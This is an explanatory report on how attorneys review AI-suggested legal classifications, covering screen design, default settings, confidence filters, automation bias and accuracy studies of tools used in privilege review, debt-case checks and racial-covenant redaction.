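# Attorney review of AI-generated legal classifications: interface design and whether reviewers override the model

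## What does it mean for an AI to surface a legal classification without deciding it?

A legal classification is a label with legal meaning for a document or part of one, such as that an email is privileged, a clause is unlawful, or a court file lacks proof of the debt. Lawyers, court staff and county officials long applied these labels by reading alone. Software has helped with the reading for more than a decade, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now read a document, propose a label and write a reason for it. In many such systems, an attorney receives the proposed label, called the *suggestion*, and makes the decision. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the suggestion, as when the model suggests "not privileged" and the attorney marks the email "privileged".

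An AI surfaces a legal classification without deciding it when it finds the item, proposes a label and shows the evidence, but the label has no effect until a person adopts it. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, a team at Google, 2026) calls this a "surfaces-not-decides design". A system described as "advisory" can still decide a great deal, depending on its default settings, screens and filters.

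### The kinds of classification

The best-studied use is document review in litigation. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over the documents that the other side has properly requested, so reviewers check whether each document is *responsive*, meaning that it contains information the request covers, and whether it is *privileged*, meaning that the party may withhold it. In a suit over faulty valves, an engineer's email about cracked valves is responsive, but a lunch invitation is not. Attorney-client privilege traditionally requires, roughly, that a communication be confidential, involve counsel and serve to get or give legal advice, and Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* applies these elements to AI tools. A manager's private email asking the company's lawyer whether to recall the valves would qualify.

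Other systems look for unlawful clauses in public records. Since 2021, California has required its counties to find and redact racial covenants, clauses in property deeds that barred people from a home because of their race. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 1940 deed from Santa Clara County that reads in part: "No persons not of the Caucasian Race shall be allowed to occupy".

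When a person sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. The court must then check whether the creditor's file meets the requirements of the statute. In Los Angeles, for example, the creditor must have sued within four years of the last payment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built and tested an assistant for this check in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.

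These labels differ in difficulty. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legal tasks, such as searching a large set of documents, from legal judgments, which are conclusions or determinations. It treats complex labels as the riskiest because mistakes in them are consequential and hard to detect. Privilege has features of both tasks and judgments, because it is one column in a review of thousands of emails, yet each entry is a conclusion about a client's rights.

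### Three tests

Whether an AI surfaces a legal classification or decides it depends on three things: whether the label takes effect if the attorney does nothing, whether the attorney sees enough information to reach a different answer, and what happens to the items the model never sends for review.

An invented email shows how a system can fail each of them. A valve maker is being sued, and its 200,000 emails include one from Dana Ruiz, a product manager, to Tom Okafor: "Do we have to tell customers about the hairline cracks before we ship? Please don't forward this." Okafor is the company's lawyer, so the email is privileged, but its text doesn't mention his job. The model's suggested label is "not privileged". The vendor says in its brochure that attorneys make all final decisions.

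Suppose the software delivers emails in batches of 500, with the model's suggestions already filled in, and closes each batch at six on Friday. If the attorney has only reached email 390 by then, Ruiz's email, number 412, goes to the other side under the model's label without any person having decided how to classify it. Santa Clara has the opposite default. State law requires the county's lawyers to review every redaction, so a deed that nobody opens stays unchanged. A default can also produce a label that came from neither the person nor the model. In the experiment that Worledge and colleagues ran with law students, the website closed each case after ten minutes and marked any unanswered requirement "satisfied", whatever the AI had suggested. This rule applied with and without AI, and was part of the experiment, not the court's tool.

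Some parties openly let the model's label stand. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, LinkedIn disclosed that its AI tool made the final decisions on responsiveness, while people checked samples from each category. *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Hastings, says the tool was no longer surfacing documents for an attorney but making the decision. The plaintiffs did not object to the tool itself. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reads the ruling of June 30, 2026 as a sign that courts will treat such review as a new form of technology-assisted review, the established practice of using software to select documents in discovery. A court may therefore accept a system that fails the first test, but the party using it cannot claim that an attorney decided each item.

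Suppose the attorney must click on every email before it moves. The screen shows the suggestion and a one-line summary, "Product manager asks colleague about customer notice", but leaves out the names. She can click "privileged", but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to. The second test is meaningful only if the evidence on the screen could change her mind. Sinha and colleagues propose showing the document, the model's reasoning, the uncertainty signal that brought the item to the attorney, and the possible labels with a confidence range for each. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes a compliance tool that shows each clause beside the rule it may breach, with a graded score instead of a yes or no. Even the full text of Ruiz's email would not be enough, because the fact that matters, Okafor's job, is in a staff directory.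 The attorney also needs time to consider the evidence. According to Worledge and colleagues, the Los Angeles court's research attorneys have on average four minutes per case for more than a dozen requirements, or less than twenty seconds for each.

The third test is the easiest to overlook, because the failure happens where attorneys don't see it. Suppose the software runs the model ten times on each email and calls in an attorney only when the answers disagree. For Ruiz's email, the model answers "not privileged" all ten times. The system registers no uncertainty and releases the email without attorney review, however well the attorneys on the case do their work.

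Sinha and colleagues simulated a filter of this type on 5,000 synthetic documents, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The share of privileged documents that the process wrongly cleared for release depended on how many documents reached an attorney:

| Arrangement | Documents sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0% | 8.3% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
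| Threshold 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Attorney reads everything | 100% | 0.4% |

At the middle setting, the model surfaced about a quarter of the documents for review and decided the rest. These percentages come from artificial documents and an old model, so they are a poor guide to any live case. Even with a better model, though, any document that the threshold doesn't surface would still get the model's label.

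Such filters are older than language models. Grossman and Cormack (2020) explain in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that lawyers have long used keywords to shrink a collection before reading it, and that they presume the discarded documents, the "null set", are non-responsive. LinkedIn also applied 25 search strings before the AI review, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid that step and to order disclosure of more error figures, including elusion, an estimate of how much responsive material is in the discarded set, but the court refused both requests.

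The harm from a missed item depends on what happens to it next. The Santa Clara project dropped every deed that the model scored below 75%, and Surani and colleagues suspect that these included a few oddly worded covenants. Any such covenants remain in the records, but they have been unenforceable since 1948. Missing a privileged email is worse if it has gone to the other side, because the opposing lawyers may already have read it.

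### Precision and recall

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a model or a person picks out the right items. Precision is the share of flagged items that should have been flagged. Recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emails are privileged, and a model flags 160, of which 120 are privileged. Its precision is 120/160, or 75%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. Low precision and low recall affect different people. In Santa Clara, as Surani and colleagues point out, low precision would burden the county's lawyers with false alarms, and low recall would leave unlawful covenants in the records.

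An attorney who reads only the flagged emails will see the 40 false alarms and get a fair sense of the precision, but she won't see the 80 privileged emails that weren't flagged. People are bad at guessing how many such items there are. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Their recall was actually 20%, with a precision of 79%.

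Losses also compound from stage to stage. If keywords let through 85% of the responsive documents, the software picks out 85% of those, and the reviewers correctly label 85% of the ones they receive, overall recall is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. A vendor's recall figure for the software alone can therefore be much higher than the recall the client gets.

### How reviewers go wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on such output while discounting information that contradicts it. Aviation research documented it long before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. An error of *commission* is following wrong advice, as when the attorney opens Ruiz's email, has Okafor's job title in front of her, and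 accepts "not privileged" anyway. An error of *omission* is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, the attorney can open all fifty emails, but the model has flagged three, and she skims past a privileged one among the other 47. If the software had never delivered that email, the omission would be the filter's error, not hers.

The legal literature does not always use "commission" and "omission" this way. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) applies them to AI-drafted text, where a fabricated citation is an error of commission and a missing precedent is an error of omission.

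Worledge and colleagues observe that accepting a wrong suggestion does the most harm when the person would have got the item right alone. This is *over-reliance*. If an attorney would have misread Ruiz's email without the AI, the suggestion did not cause her mistake. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting suggestions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. If eight of ten suggestions are right, an attorney relies appropriately by accepting those eight and overriding the other two. An attorney who accepts all ten will be right 80% of the time, which may look respectable in a report, but she will have caught neither error.

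### The dispute

Many lawyers and system builders regard attorney review as a real safeguard. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* advises litigation teams to build human checkpoints into their use of generative AI, and predicted no broad shift in 2026 to AI as the main tool for responsiveness and privilege decisions. The New York court rules and bar guidance that Williams analyses likewise treat careful human review as sufficient protection. This confidence has some experimental support, since the law students who worked with the Los Angeles assistant caught most of its mistakes.

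Critics answer that review can become a formality in which a person simply signs off on the machine's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry most about institutions where the law presupposes a human decision but a machine in fact steers it. Williams makes a related point about lawyers who certify that they have checked AI-assisted filings. The certificate establishes that a review took place, but not that it was any good. That depends on how often the tool fails and how often people notice, and for most legal work nobody has measured either. This lack of evidence does not show that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it does mean that a signature cannot rule it out.

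A third view is that overrides can do harm. If a model classifies 95 of 100 items correctly, and an attorney corrects three of its five mistakes but overturns six of its correct answers, only 92 end up correct. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may push people into this kind of overcorrection, which would harm both the organisation and the people whose cases it decides. Human reviewers working without software also miss a lot. Grossman and Cormack report that human reviewers in their 2011 study had an average recall of about 59%, and that two software-assisted methods did at least as well as exhaustive manual review. They add that most of the rival methods in official trials did worse, so the argument holds only for a model that has been shown to be accurate on the task at hand.

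In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students working with it were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the seventh, whether the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint did, the assistant alone scored 93% and students working with it scored 91%.

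Accuracy figures like these weight every error equally, but lawyers consider some errors worse than others. An attorney who wrongly marks an ordinary email "privileged" withholds a document the other side was entitled to see, but a court can still order its release. An attorney who lets Ruiz's email through discloses a client's request for legal advice. Six needless overrides of the first kind may be acceptable if reviewers also prevent three disclosures of the second kind.

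## How do a document and its suggested classification reach the attorney?

Before a document reaches an attorney, software usually converts it to text, picks out the parts that seem to matter and attaches a label. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a fact that would have made the attorney disagree with the label. Researchers have described two legal AI systems in enough detail to trace a document from the original file to the attorney's decision: the debt-case assistant in Los Angeles and the search for racial covenants in Santa Clara County. Commercial vendors disclose less about how their models work, but Relativity, which sells document-review software, publishes detailed manuals for its screens.

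### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The file in a Los Angeles debt case averages about 55 pages. It contains the complaint, the request for default judgment and often one or more sworn declarations with business records attached. Some files are text and others are scanned images. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues designed with the court's judges and research attorneys, checks each file against seven legal requirements, which it splits into smaller questions. For the time limit, for instance, it checks whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, whether evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the creditor sued within four years of it. If any answer is no, the file fails that requirement.

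The software first uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert images of letters in the file into searchable text. The team compared several OCR programs on ten cases and chose one from Microsoft's Azure service that preserves headings and tables. A figure in a debt file's table may mean little without its column heading. The software then divides the text at the page breaks, which keeps each page's tables and headings together.

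To retrieve relevant pages, the software next turns each page into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that pages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with a search query the team wrote for each step, then fetches the four or ten pages closest to the query, depending on the requirement. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, therefore doesn't receive most of an average file for any one question. In the 20 cases the team used for development, retrieval rarely missed a relevant page.

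The model then copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the question. The software searches the file for each quote, allowing for differences in spacing and small copying errors. It replaces the model's version with the file's exact wording and discards any quote it can't find. After this check, the model receives the remaining quotes and answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the quotes by number.

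Other systems write the answer and citations together, or write the answer first and then look for support. If the answer comes first, the software may attach whichever passage is closest to the model's existing conclusion. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together. In earlier work, three members of the Los Angeles team also found that answers built from quotes had more precise and more complete citations than those from commercial systems.

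The matching step confirms that a quote is in the file, but not that the quote settles the question or that nothing else in the file contradicts it. Suppose the complaint and a declaration both put the last payment in December 2022, but an account statement on page 41 shows that the debtor last paid in 2018. If retrieval misses page 41, the attorney sees two genuine quotes, an explanation that accurately reflects them, and the wrong label. OCR errors can also get through. If the software misreads a digit in a scanned date, the quote will still match because it is checked against the same misread text. The attorney would have to look at the page image to notice the error.

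On the reviewer's screen, each requirement is a tab that opens to show its smaller questions and the section of the statute behind each one. In the example that Worledge and colleagues reproduce, the question is whether the complaint gives the date of last payment. The screen shows the AI's recommendation, "Satisfied", below the question, with a one-sentence explanation that the complaint puts the last payment on December 4, 2022. It then shows the supporting sentence from the complaint and a link to page 2, which opens the original page and, where possible, highlights the passage in blue. The reviewer's choice between "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied" is at the bottom, so she reaches it after reading the AI's answer.

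A sidebar lists the basic facts of the case and labels two of them, the account number and the creditor that wrote off the debt, "Identified with AI." The label is useful because later steps can draw on the general information the assistant gathers first. If the assistant picks out the wrong creditor, it may look for the wrong company's records.

The screen has no confidence score, so the attorney has to judge each suggestion by its evidence. A "Satisfied" suggestion normally comes with a passage to read, but when the assistant suggests "Not Satisfied" because it found no contract in the file, there may be nothing to click on, and the attorney has to search the file herself to check. The team designed the assistant to flag a requirement whenever it finds too little evidence. If retrieval misses a valid contract, the result is a false alarm, which could delay a creditor with a good case if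 the attorney accepts it.

The design's main test so far was with law students, not the court's own attorneys on live cases. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court. The court is still revising its criteria, and each revision requires changes to both the software's questions and the staff's instructions. The team built the requirements as separate modules for this reason, but acknowledges that putting legal rules into software makes them more work to change.

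### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

The court in Los Angeles already knows which cases need a decision, but Santa Clara County first had to find the deeds with racial covenants. Its archive holds 24 million property records on more than 84 million pages. In late 2022, two staff members read 89,000 of those pages and found about 400 racial covenants. Surani and colleagues calculate that one person reading a page a minute would need almost 160 years of continuous work to read the whole archive.

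The AI search covered 5.2 million pages of deeds from before 1980. It excluded later records, which contain protected information such as Social Security numbers, and handwritten deeds from before 1902, which none of the OCR programs tested could read. County lawyers would therefore get no suggestions for records in either group.

Tesseract, a popular free OCR program, dropped words and scrambled passages even in typed deeds, so the team switched to docTR, which still made errors such as "Caucian" for "Caucasian". A simple keyword search misses misspellings like this. It also flags harmless uses of words, since "white" may be a surname or part of a street name.

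The team compared five ways of detecting covenants. Two were keyword searches, one of which tolerated misspellings. Two used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with and without examples of correctly labelled deeds. The fifth used Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, which the team *fine-tuned*, meaning that they trained it further on labelled deeds from Santa Clara and seven other counties. They had 3,801 labelled pages, trained the model on about 80% of them and held back 739 as a test:

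| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search allowing misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

The fine-tuned model processed all 5.2 million pages in six days for $258. The same job would have cost about $13,600 using GPT-3.5 prompted with two examples, or $1.4 million using minimum-wage staff.

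A precision of 100% on this test did not guarantee similar precision in the archive. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand deeds in the full collection. Only about 200 test pages had no covenant. A model that wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand would probably produce no false alarms on those pages, but it would produce about 5,200 over 5.2 million pages. However, the labelled data included clean pages that earlier versions of the model had wrongly flagged, and these are harder to classify than the average deed.

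The model did produce false alarms when the team ran it on the whole collection. Several came from deeds of the 1960s and 1970s, some of which contained "fair housing" clauses, the opposite of racial covenants. One began, "No owner shall, either directly or indirectly, forbid or restrict the conveyance", and went on to protect buyers of any race or religion. The model flagged these clauses because they mentioned racial restrictions. The training data contained no such language, and the Santa Clara pages in the test all dated from before the 1940s.

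The remedy relied on the model's confidence score. For each page, the model produces one raw number for the word "yes" and another for "no". A standard formula, the *softmax*, turns them into a percentage:

confidence = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw numbers are 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the confidence is about 88%. If they are equal, it is 50%. A score of 75% means the model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no". Surani and colleagues found that more than 90% of the later false alarms scored below 75%, while no covenant they knew to be genuine did. They therefore dropped everything below 75%. They also dropped any clause containing "fair housing".

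Their account of the threshold is slightly inconsistent, because they also describe 75% as the value that worked best in the original test. Either way, they chose it by looking at results, so it may not suit another county's deeds. The threshold also can't help with the model's high-confidence mistakes, and the phrase filter could remove a genuine covenant that happens to mention fair housing.

The team then drew 200 of the remaining flagged deeds at random and found two false positives, which puts precision at 99% (95% confidence interval 96.4% to 99.7%). Across the roughly 7,500 deeds the search identified, this would mean about 75 mistakes, with a range of about 20 to 270. The sample is better evidence of precision than the earlier test because it came from the real archive, but it doesn't measure recall because it contained only flagged deeds.

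To show a reader where the covenant is, the software has to locate the model's answer on the scanned page. The model returns the clause as text, often with small differences from the OCR version. The software slides a window of the same length along the text of the deed, compares the three-letter sequences at each position with those in the model's answer, and picks the closest match. Because the OCR program records where each character sits on the page, the software can then draw a box round the clause. The Los Angeles assistant discards a quote that it can't find, but Surani and colleagues describe no minimum similarity for a match. If the model invented a clause, the software might still draw a box round the most similar real text. A lawyer who took the box as proof without reading the words in it would miss the error.

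#### What county counsel does

The search replaced only the first steps of the county's existing process. The recorder's staff still review the results. They then highlight the unlawful language in each deed and send it to the county's lawyers through DocuSign, an electronic signature service. The lawyers can approve the redaction, reject it or ask for corrections.

Under the section of the state Government Code that Counsel Stack reproduces, counsel must determine whether the original deed contains an unlawful restriction, and the recorder must refuse to record the change if counsel finds none. The official form has one line for approving the redaction and another for refusing it. Counsel normally has up to three months to respond, and the section has no provision that counts silence as approval.

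One approval can affect many homes, because it removes the covenant from all the property the original document covered. A single covenant in the Southgate neighbourhood of Palo Alto applied to 196 homes. The consequences of a mistake are limited, though, because the county must keep the unredacted record and, according to the text of the law on FindLaw, is not liable for missing a covenant or redacting a lawful clause.

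Surani and colleagues report that attorneys have confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants. Louis Chiaramonte, the assistant county clerk-recorder, gave a similar figure in November 2024 in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County*, saying that the county had recorded 4,500 of the 7,500 potential covenants and was still confirming the rest. Santa Clara County Counsel's undated page, *Removing racist restrictions from real estate documents*, gives a lower count of almost 2,000 approved deeds, which may come from an earlier stage of the work.

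None of these sources gives the number of deeds that counsel rejected, and neither the county nor the researchers appear to have published a rejection rate. The 3,000 deeds left over in 2024 can't be counted as rejections, because the county had not finished with them. The law doesn't require the figure either. It provides for reports to the legislature on each county's progress, which may include the number of documents identified, but it does not mention refusals. Under the Sacramento County Clerk/Recorder's *Restrictive Covenant Program Implementation Plan*, by contrast, staff keep a spreadsheet of the documents that counsel did not approve and provide it on request.

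The missing number would be informative because the sample of 200 gives some idea of what to expect. If about 1% of the deeds were flagged by mistake, careful lawyers should have rejected around 45 of the first 4,500, unless the recorder's staff had already removed them. A count of 4,500 approvals could reflect careful review or lawyers approving whatever they received.

Few covenants reach counsel any other way. Chiaramonte told the local news site San José Spotlight that fewer than a dozen of the county's redactions began with a resident's request (*Los Gatos resident aims to erase racist language in Santa Clara County*). If the search misses a deed, its owner is unlikely to request a redaction.

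### Commercial review screens

Relativity's aiR for Review applies a language model to the documents in a lawsuit or investigation. The product overview, *aiR for Review*, compares the process to training a human reviewer. The legal team writes instructions about the case and what counts as relevant, runs the tool on some documents, checks the results, and explains more fully whatever the tool got wrong.

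For each document, the tool produces a prediction, a score, a rationale, a set of "considerations" and citations. The considerations serve as a counterargument, listing the assumptions behind the prediction and any facts that could reverse it. For the engineer's email about cracked valves, the prediction might be "relevant", with a rationale that the email describes the defect at issue in the lawsuit. The considerations might include the caveat that the email doesn't name the valve model, so it could concern a different product. An attorney who knows the company's products could settle that point quickly, but she might not have thought of it without the note.

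Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means highly relevant and 2 means borderline. Until April 2026, a score of 0 meant that a document was junk, such as a system file. It now also covers clearly irrelevant documents, so the meaning of a 0 in older results depends on which version produced them. The score grades how relevant a document is, whereas the Santa Clara percentage measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". A score of 2 may mean that a document has only a loose connection to the case, but it doesn't indicate how likely that assessment is to be right.

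The same document can also get a different score if the team runs the tool again. According to Relativity, scores typically move by one level, and large jumps are rare. A move from 1 to 2 changes a document from "not relevant" to "borderline", and a legal team may use that cutoff to decide what a lawyer reads.

The relevance tool also checks its citations automatically. It shows up to five excerpts per document. If it can't find an excerpt in the document, or if the excerpt comes from the team's own instructions, it marks the result as an error and replaces the score with −1. Relativity advises running the document again and, if that fails, having a person review it. These errors usually come from formatting, especially in spreadsheets and PDF forms, and Relativity describes truly unsupported citations as extremely rare. According to Relativity's *aiR for Privilege Analysis* (2026), the company's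 separate privilege tool is more lenient, keeping the suspect citation on the screen with a warning and showing another warning at the top of the viewer.

When an attorney opens a document, the results appear in a pane on the left and the cited passages are highlighted in the text. The pane shows, in order, a topic and summary, the details of the analysis, the prediction, the rationale and considerations, and the citations, which she can click to jump to the passages (Relativity, 2026). The tool writes the summary without using the team's instructions, so the summary is the same whatever the lawsuit is about. It can therefore leave out the detail that matters in the case, as the summary of Dana Ruiz's email left out the names.

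Attorneys can also work from a list of documents without opening each one. For these lists, Relativity (2026) recommends columns for the topic, summary, score and prediction, and says that the rationale, considerations and citations tend to be less helpful there because they are long. That is sensible for sorting thousands of documents, but an attorney who made decisions from the list would have very little to check the label against.

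#### Two law firms' accounts

Jones, Bourke and colleagues (2025), in *AI implementation 03*, describe how the Australian law firm Clayton Utz used the AI review in Relativity's online platform for a case in the Queensland Supreme Court. The firm had five working days for the first round of assessing 34,000 documents against ten issues. The AI finished in under five hours, at 6,800 documents an hour, compared with about 60 for a human reviewer. Lawyers then checked the documents it had marked relevant or borderline, with the AI's rationale visible beside each one. They also reviewed by hand any documents the AI couldn't process.

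For the non-relevant documents, the firm relied on tests of the instructions before the main run and further analysis afterwards, instead of sending each document to a lawyer. Jones and colleagues call the results accurate and consistent, and report that the work took a quarter of the time and money of a traditional review. They don't report error rates, how often the lawyers disagreed with the AI, or how many relevant documents the process missed.

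Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes an antitrust case in which a lawyer at the firm used the privilege tool on roughly 500,000 documents. Before the tool could run, a lawyer spent almost two weeks working out whether each law firm, attorney and outside party in the documents was on the client's side. If someone had entered Tom Okafor as the company's lawyer at this stage, the tool could have used his role when classifying Ruiz's email.

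The author did not rely much on the rationales and considerations. The categories were more useful because they separated documents that needed different kinds of checking. One category held messages to or from an attorney with no apparent legal advice, and another held documents with legal jargon but no apparent attorney. Ruiz's email contains no jargon, so it might have fit neither category if the tool had not identified Okafor as an attorney. The firm estimates that it saved 75% of the cost of having people read everything, although it still needed extensive human checks, partly because the tool flags documents broadly to avoid missing privileged ones. This is one lawyer's experience on one case, but it suggests that reviewers may make little use of the explanations a vendor puts on the screen. It does not show whether explanations help the reviewers who do read them.

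### What the attorney sees, and what happens by default

The three designs differ most in which items they send to a person and in what happens if that person does nothing:

| | Default Assistant | Santa Clara search | aiR for Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that reach a reviewer | In the trial, every requirement in each assigned case | Deeds scoring at least 75%, after a check by the recorder's staff | Whichever documents the legal team selects |
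| Evidence with the label | Explanation and quotes, linked to the page | Highlighted clause on the deed | Rationale, counterargument and quotes |
| Sign of uncertainty | None | Score used to filter deeds | Grade that includes "borderline" |
| If nobody acts | "Satisfied" in the trial; no published rule for court use | Deed stays unchanged | Attorney's coding field stays as it was |

All three show the attorney the most evidence when the model has found something. In Los Angeles, this helps with the most harmful mistake, a wrong "Satisfied", which can lead to a judgment against someone who should have won. That label usually comes with a quote the attorney can check. In document review, the dangerous mistake is often a wrong "not relevant" or "not privileged". Relativity's tool generally leaves the citations empty for documents it predicts are not relevant, so an attorney who opens one has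 to find any overlooked passage herself. The Santa Clara lawyers never receive the pages the model rejected.

The defaults also depend on how the review team uses the software. Relativity's tool stores its predictions in separate fields and does not fill in the field where attorneys record their decisions. But once a team is satisfied with the predictions, it can copy them into the decision field for a whole set of documents at once, a step known as *mass-tagging*. The same product can therefore support a review in which a lawyer reads every document or one in which a lawyer approves thousands of labels with a single command.

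Mass-tagging can also make the records less useful for finding the model's errors. Relativity (2025) describes a dashboard that identifies conflicts between the tool's predictions and the reviewers' decisions, but only for documents that already have a reviewer's decision. If a team has filled in those decisions by copying the predictions, the two will agree on every document, including the ones the model got wrong.

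## How often are the suggestions, and the attorneys, wrong?

If an attorney overrides 2% of a model's suggestions, the attorney may be checking carelessly, or the model may be wrong only 2% of the time. Telling which requires knowing how many suggestions were wrong. Among the uses of legal AI, Williams finds a body of evidence on accuracy only for document review in litigation. Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell the software or work with it. All of it depends on comparing the model with attorneys, who often disagree with one another.

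### A test on 1,600 documents

Robert Keeling and three other lawyers at Redgrave, an American firm that specialises in electronic discovery, tested Relativity's aiR for Review on documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Their article appears in the University of Florida's Journal of Technology Law & Policy, in the 2026 issue *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference*. With the client and an outside vendor, they chose 1,600 documents, mainly emails and attachments. They wrote instructions for the tool and revised them twice after trials on batches of fifty documents. They understood that the tool was using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

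Two attorneys who had led the original review supplied the *gold labels*, the answers the study treats as correct. They split the 1,600 documents between them, so each document got one attorney's judgment.

| Tool's prediction | Documents | Responsive, according to the attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 (85%) |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 (19%) |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 (2%) |
| Junk | 62 | 2 (3%) |
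| Error, no prediction | 16 | 9 (56%) |

The attorneys found 559 responsive documents. If only "relevant" counts as a positive answer, the tool's recall was 469/559, or 83.9%, and its precision was 469/554, or 84.7%. If "borderline" counts too, recall rises to 96.2% and precision falls to 58.4%. The final article replaces the 89% recall given in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, an excerpt by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues released before publication.

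An attorney who reads the "relevant" documents will find a mistake in about one of every seven, but in the "not relevant" group she would have to read sixty to find one. If she checks only the "relevant" group, she will miss all 90 responsive documents that the tool put elsewhere. Reading the 368 borderline documents as well would recover 69 of them.

The tool did worse when the team asked it to sort the same documents by legal issue. One issue covered only the year 2023, but the tool reads a document's text and not its date field, so it flagged documents from other years too. Only 17 of the 93 it flagged were right. On another issue, 64 of 100 flagged documents were right and the tool missed eight, which makes a precision of 64% and a recall of 89%. (The article prints these two figures roughly the other way round.)

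The team also tried the tool on the company's workpapers, many of them spreadsheets, forms and checklists, and gave up after a sample of fifty. The extracted text didn't show which boxes on a checklist were ticked. An attorney who opened the original document could easily correct mistakes like these, because she would see information the model never received.

### Eighteen hours against 1,123

Redgrave followed this in June 2026 with a larger comparison on 45,004 documents from the public archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. A document counted as responsive only if it concerned compliance with federal rules, or violation or reckless disregard of them. A mention of opioid sales wasn't enough. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the review with aiR took about 18 hours of attorney time. The conventional review took 24 people about 1,123 hours over seven working days. They used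 *active learning*, older software that learns from each reviewer's decisions which documents to show next.

Redgrave ran the study and supervised both reviews. The conventional reviewers worked for Cimplifi, a document-review company, and didn't know they were part of a study, according to the company's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). Relativity, which makes both aiR and the active-learning software, distributes the report and calls the study independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Keeling's summary appeared on Relativity's blog. Neither that summary nor the two companies' announcements name a funder.

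The gold label came from one expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing anyone else's answers and marked 73 responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and added 95% confidence intervals:

| | aiR | Conventional review |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney hours | 18 | 1,123 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
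| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |

By these percentages, aiR flagged about 224 of the 1,000 documents, 160 of them wrongly, and missed nine. The conventional review flagged about 120, 73 of them wrongly, and missed 26. An attorney checking aiR's positive suggestions here should therefore override about five in seven, compared with one in seven in the subpoena matter, although both matters used the same product.

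Keeling attributes the low precision to the rarity of responsive documents, which made up 7% of the sample, compared with 35% in the subpoena study. Cormack and Grossman doubt this explanation. In trials from 2009, older software reached a precision of 67% to 88% on collections where at most 1.5% of the emails were responsive.

The 18 hours also exclude the time needed to check what the tool flagged. If it flagged the same share of the whole collection, reviewers would have about 10,000 documents to check. The conventional team reviewed roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, so at that pace the checking would take another 250 to 330 hours. The tool would still save a lot of time, but the advertised 98% reduction applies to a process in which no one checks the model's labels.

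Cormack and Grossman object that the two recall figures measure different things. The conventional review's figure counts only documents that the software put forward and a contract lawyer then marked responsive. The aiR figure counts every responsive document the tool flagged, without a lawyer's review. When the contract lawyers' decisions are applied to both sets, recall is 64% for the conventional review and 59.5% for aiR. When they are applied to neither, it is 97.2% and 88%, though Cormack and Grossman accept that the older software would probably cost too much to use that way. They also have an interest in the comparison, since they developed rival methods that they found to be as effective as aiR.

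Attorney review may itself introduce errors. By the expert's standard, giving the contract lawyers the final decision would have cut aiR's recall from 88% to 59.5%, because they rejected many responsive documents that the tool had found. But these lawyers never saw aiR's suggestions or reasons, and might have decided differently if they had.

The conventional team's own quality check missed the problem. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the team sampled the documents it had set aside and concluded it had found 100% of the responsive material, when the true figure was 64%. If a reviewer reads a responsive document and wrongly rejects it, the software learns from the rejection and the standard check can't detect the mistake.

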